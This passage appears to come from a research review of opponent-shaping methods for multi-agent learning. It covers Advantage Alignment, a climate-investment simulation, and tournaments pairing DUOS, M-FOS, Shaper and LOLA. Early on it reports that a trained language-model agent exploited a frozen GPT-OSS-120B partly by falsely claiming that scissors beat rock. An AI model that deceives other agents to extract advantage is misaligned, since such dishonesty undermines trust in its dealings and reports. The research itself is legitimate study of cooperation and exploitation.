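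A harder test is to train a new agent to beat a frozen one. In the study, the first frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent had begun to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. When the frozen agent was one trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. A policy trained with Advantage Alignment can therefore change what another learner does, at least when that learner can practise against it for a long time.

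The method did not always work. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, failed, with the model producing malformed text. The study had not adjusted the settings for Olmo.

Without the new term, the agents became greedy in every run, even with earlier versions of themselves as opponents. This fits Weis and colleagues' account, because old copies of a greedy agent are not a varied group of partners. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate through ordinary training, since these models already adapt to what they read and have seen many kinds of behaviour. Neither paper tests this by training language models against a broad mix of unfamiliar agents.

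The agents cooperate here because of credit that the designer builds in. During training, the method needs the co-player's advantages, which two competing companies would not normally share. The study acknowledges this and notes that the finished policy uses only the agent's own observations. A company could therefore train such an agent against copies of itself and deploy it among unfamiliar agents, but the company would be choosing to train for reciprocity. The result does not show that separate companies, each training for its own return, would arrive at the same policy.

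### More than two agents

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to an economic simulation with five companies and three investors. The companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and the investors decide which companies to fund. Climate events destroy capital over a simulated century. The modified advantage has one extra term for each co-player.

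Spending on mitigation can create the same conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if a company spends $1 to prevent $3 of damage that five companies would have shared equally, the group gains $2 overall, but the company loses $0.40 because its own share of the savings is only $0.60.

The original simulation did not have this conflict because mitigation was so ineffective that the outcome barely changed even when investors cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores. Duque and colleagues made the parameter that controls mitigation's effect on climate risk 70 times larger, so cooperation became worthwhile for the group. In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without rewards for environmentally conscious investing. Duque and colleagues attribute the gain to more strategic rather than higher spending on mitigation.

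They defend the change by arguing that real climate policy also sets short-term private interests against a larger common benefit. The experiment shows that the method can work with eight agents and continuous choices. It provides little evidence about how much real companies should spend, because the effect that creates the dilemma is 70 times larger than in the original calibration.

### A learned rule and its rivals

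DUOS, the learning rule that Lee and colleagues trained, uses only its agent's own experience and has no formula for influence or reciprocity. It had the best average score across the five games in their tournament, coming first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, second in matching pennies, third in both Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS went from cooperating about half the time to cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16%. To test whether DUOS had taught the naive learner to cooperate, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so DUOS's success depended on how it changed its policy over time. This was not the case in the Coin Game, where its learned rule was almost identical to an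 ordinary policy gradient.

Two DUOS agents that start from random policies soon cooperate in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma. But when DUOS trains against a copy of itself, both copies receive credit for the average of their returns. The table shows how this affects a single round.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

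Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The cooperation between copies is therefore not evidence that purely self-interested agents would cooperate.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared credit by noting that both copies use the same rule and the games are symmetric. Any change to the rule affects both players equally, so the average return is an unbiased estimate of what one copy can expect. This argument works for a designer who controls the rule every copy uses, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep the rule if it could switch while its co-player kept it.

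M-FOS provides better evidence on this point because each agent trains on its own reward. Lee and colleagues found that when M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, its score against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma was the second lowest of nine methods. When it started against naive learners and trained against another M-FOS agent increasingly often, the two averaged 2.99, almost full cooperation. So agents with separate rewards can learn to cooperate, as Meulemans and colleagues' account predicts, but whether they do depends on the order of their training partners. In the Coin Game, only one of three runs with the original code met Lee and colleagues' standard for reproducing cooperation in self-play.

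The tournament also shows what happens when agents using different methods try to influence each other. The table gives the reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over 50 matches of 20 rounds each.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and Shaper | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| DUOS and Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
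| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Two DUOS agents | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Only the last pair comes as close to the 3 each that mutual cooperation would bring. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, so neither had met a co-player that tried to extort it in return. DUOS earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, but it had the highest average because it avoided the worst outcomes and exploited the naive learner almost completely.

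In Chicken, the same two methods behaved like Stone's bullies. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. When the two methods played each other, M-FOS averaged 0.06 and Shaper averaged 0.26. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, did not give way either and averaged 0.11 against M-FOS. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken did give way and earned 0.98, but this also helped raise M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31 in a tournament without Shaper.
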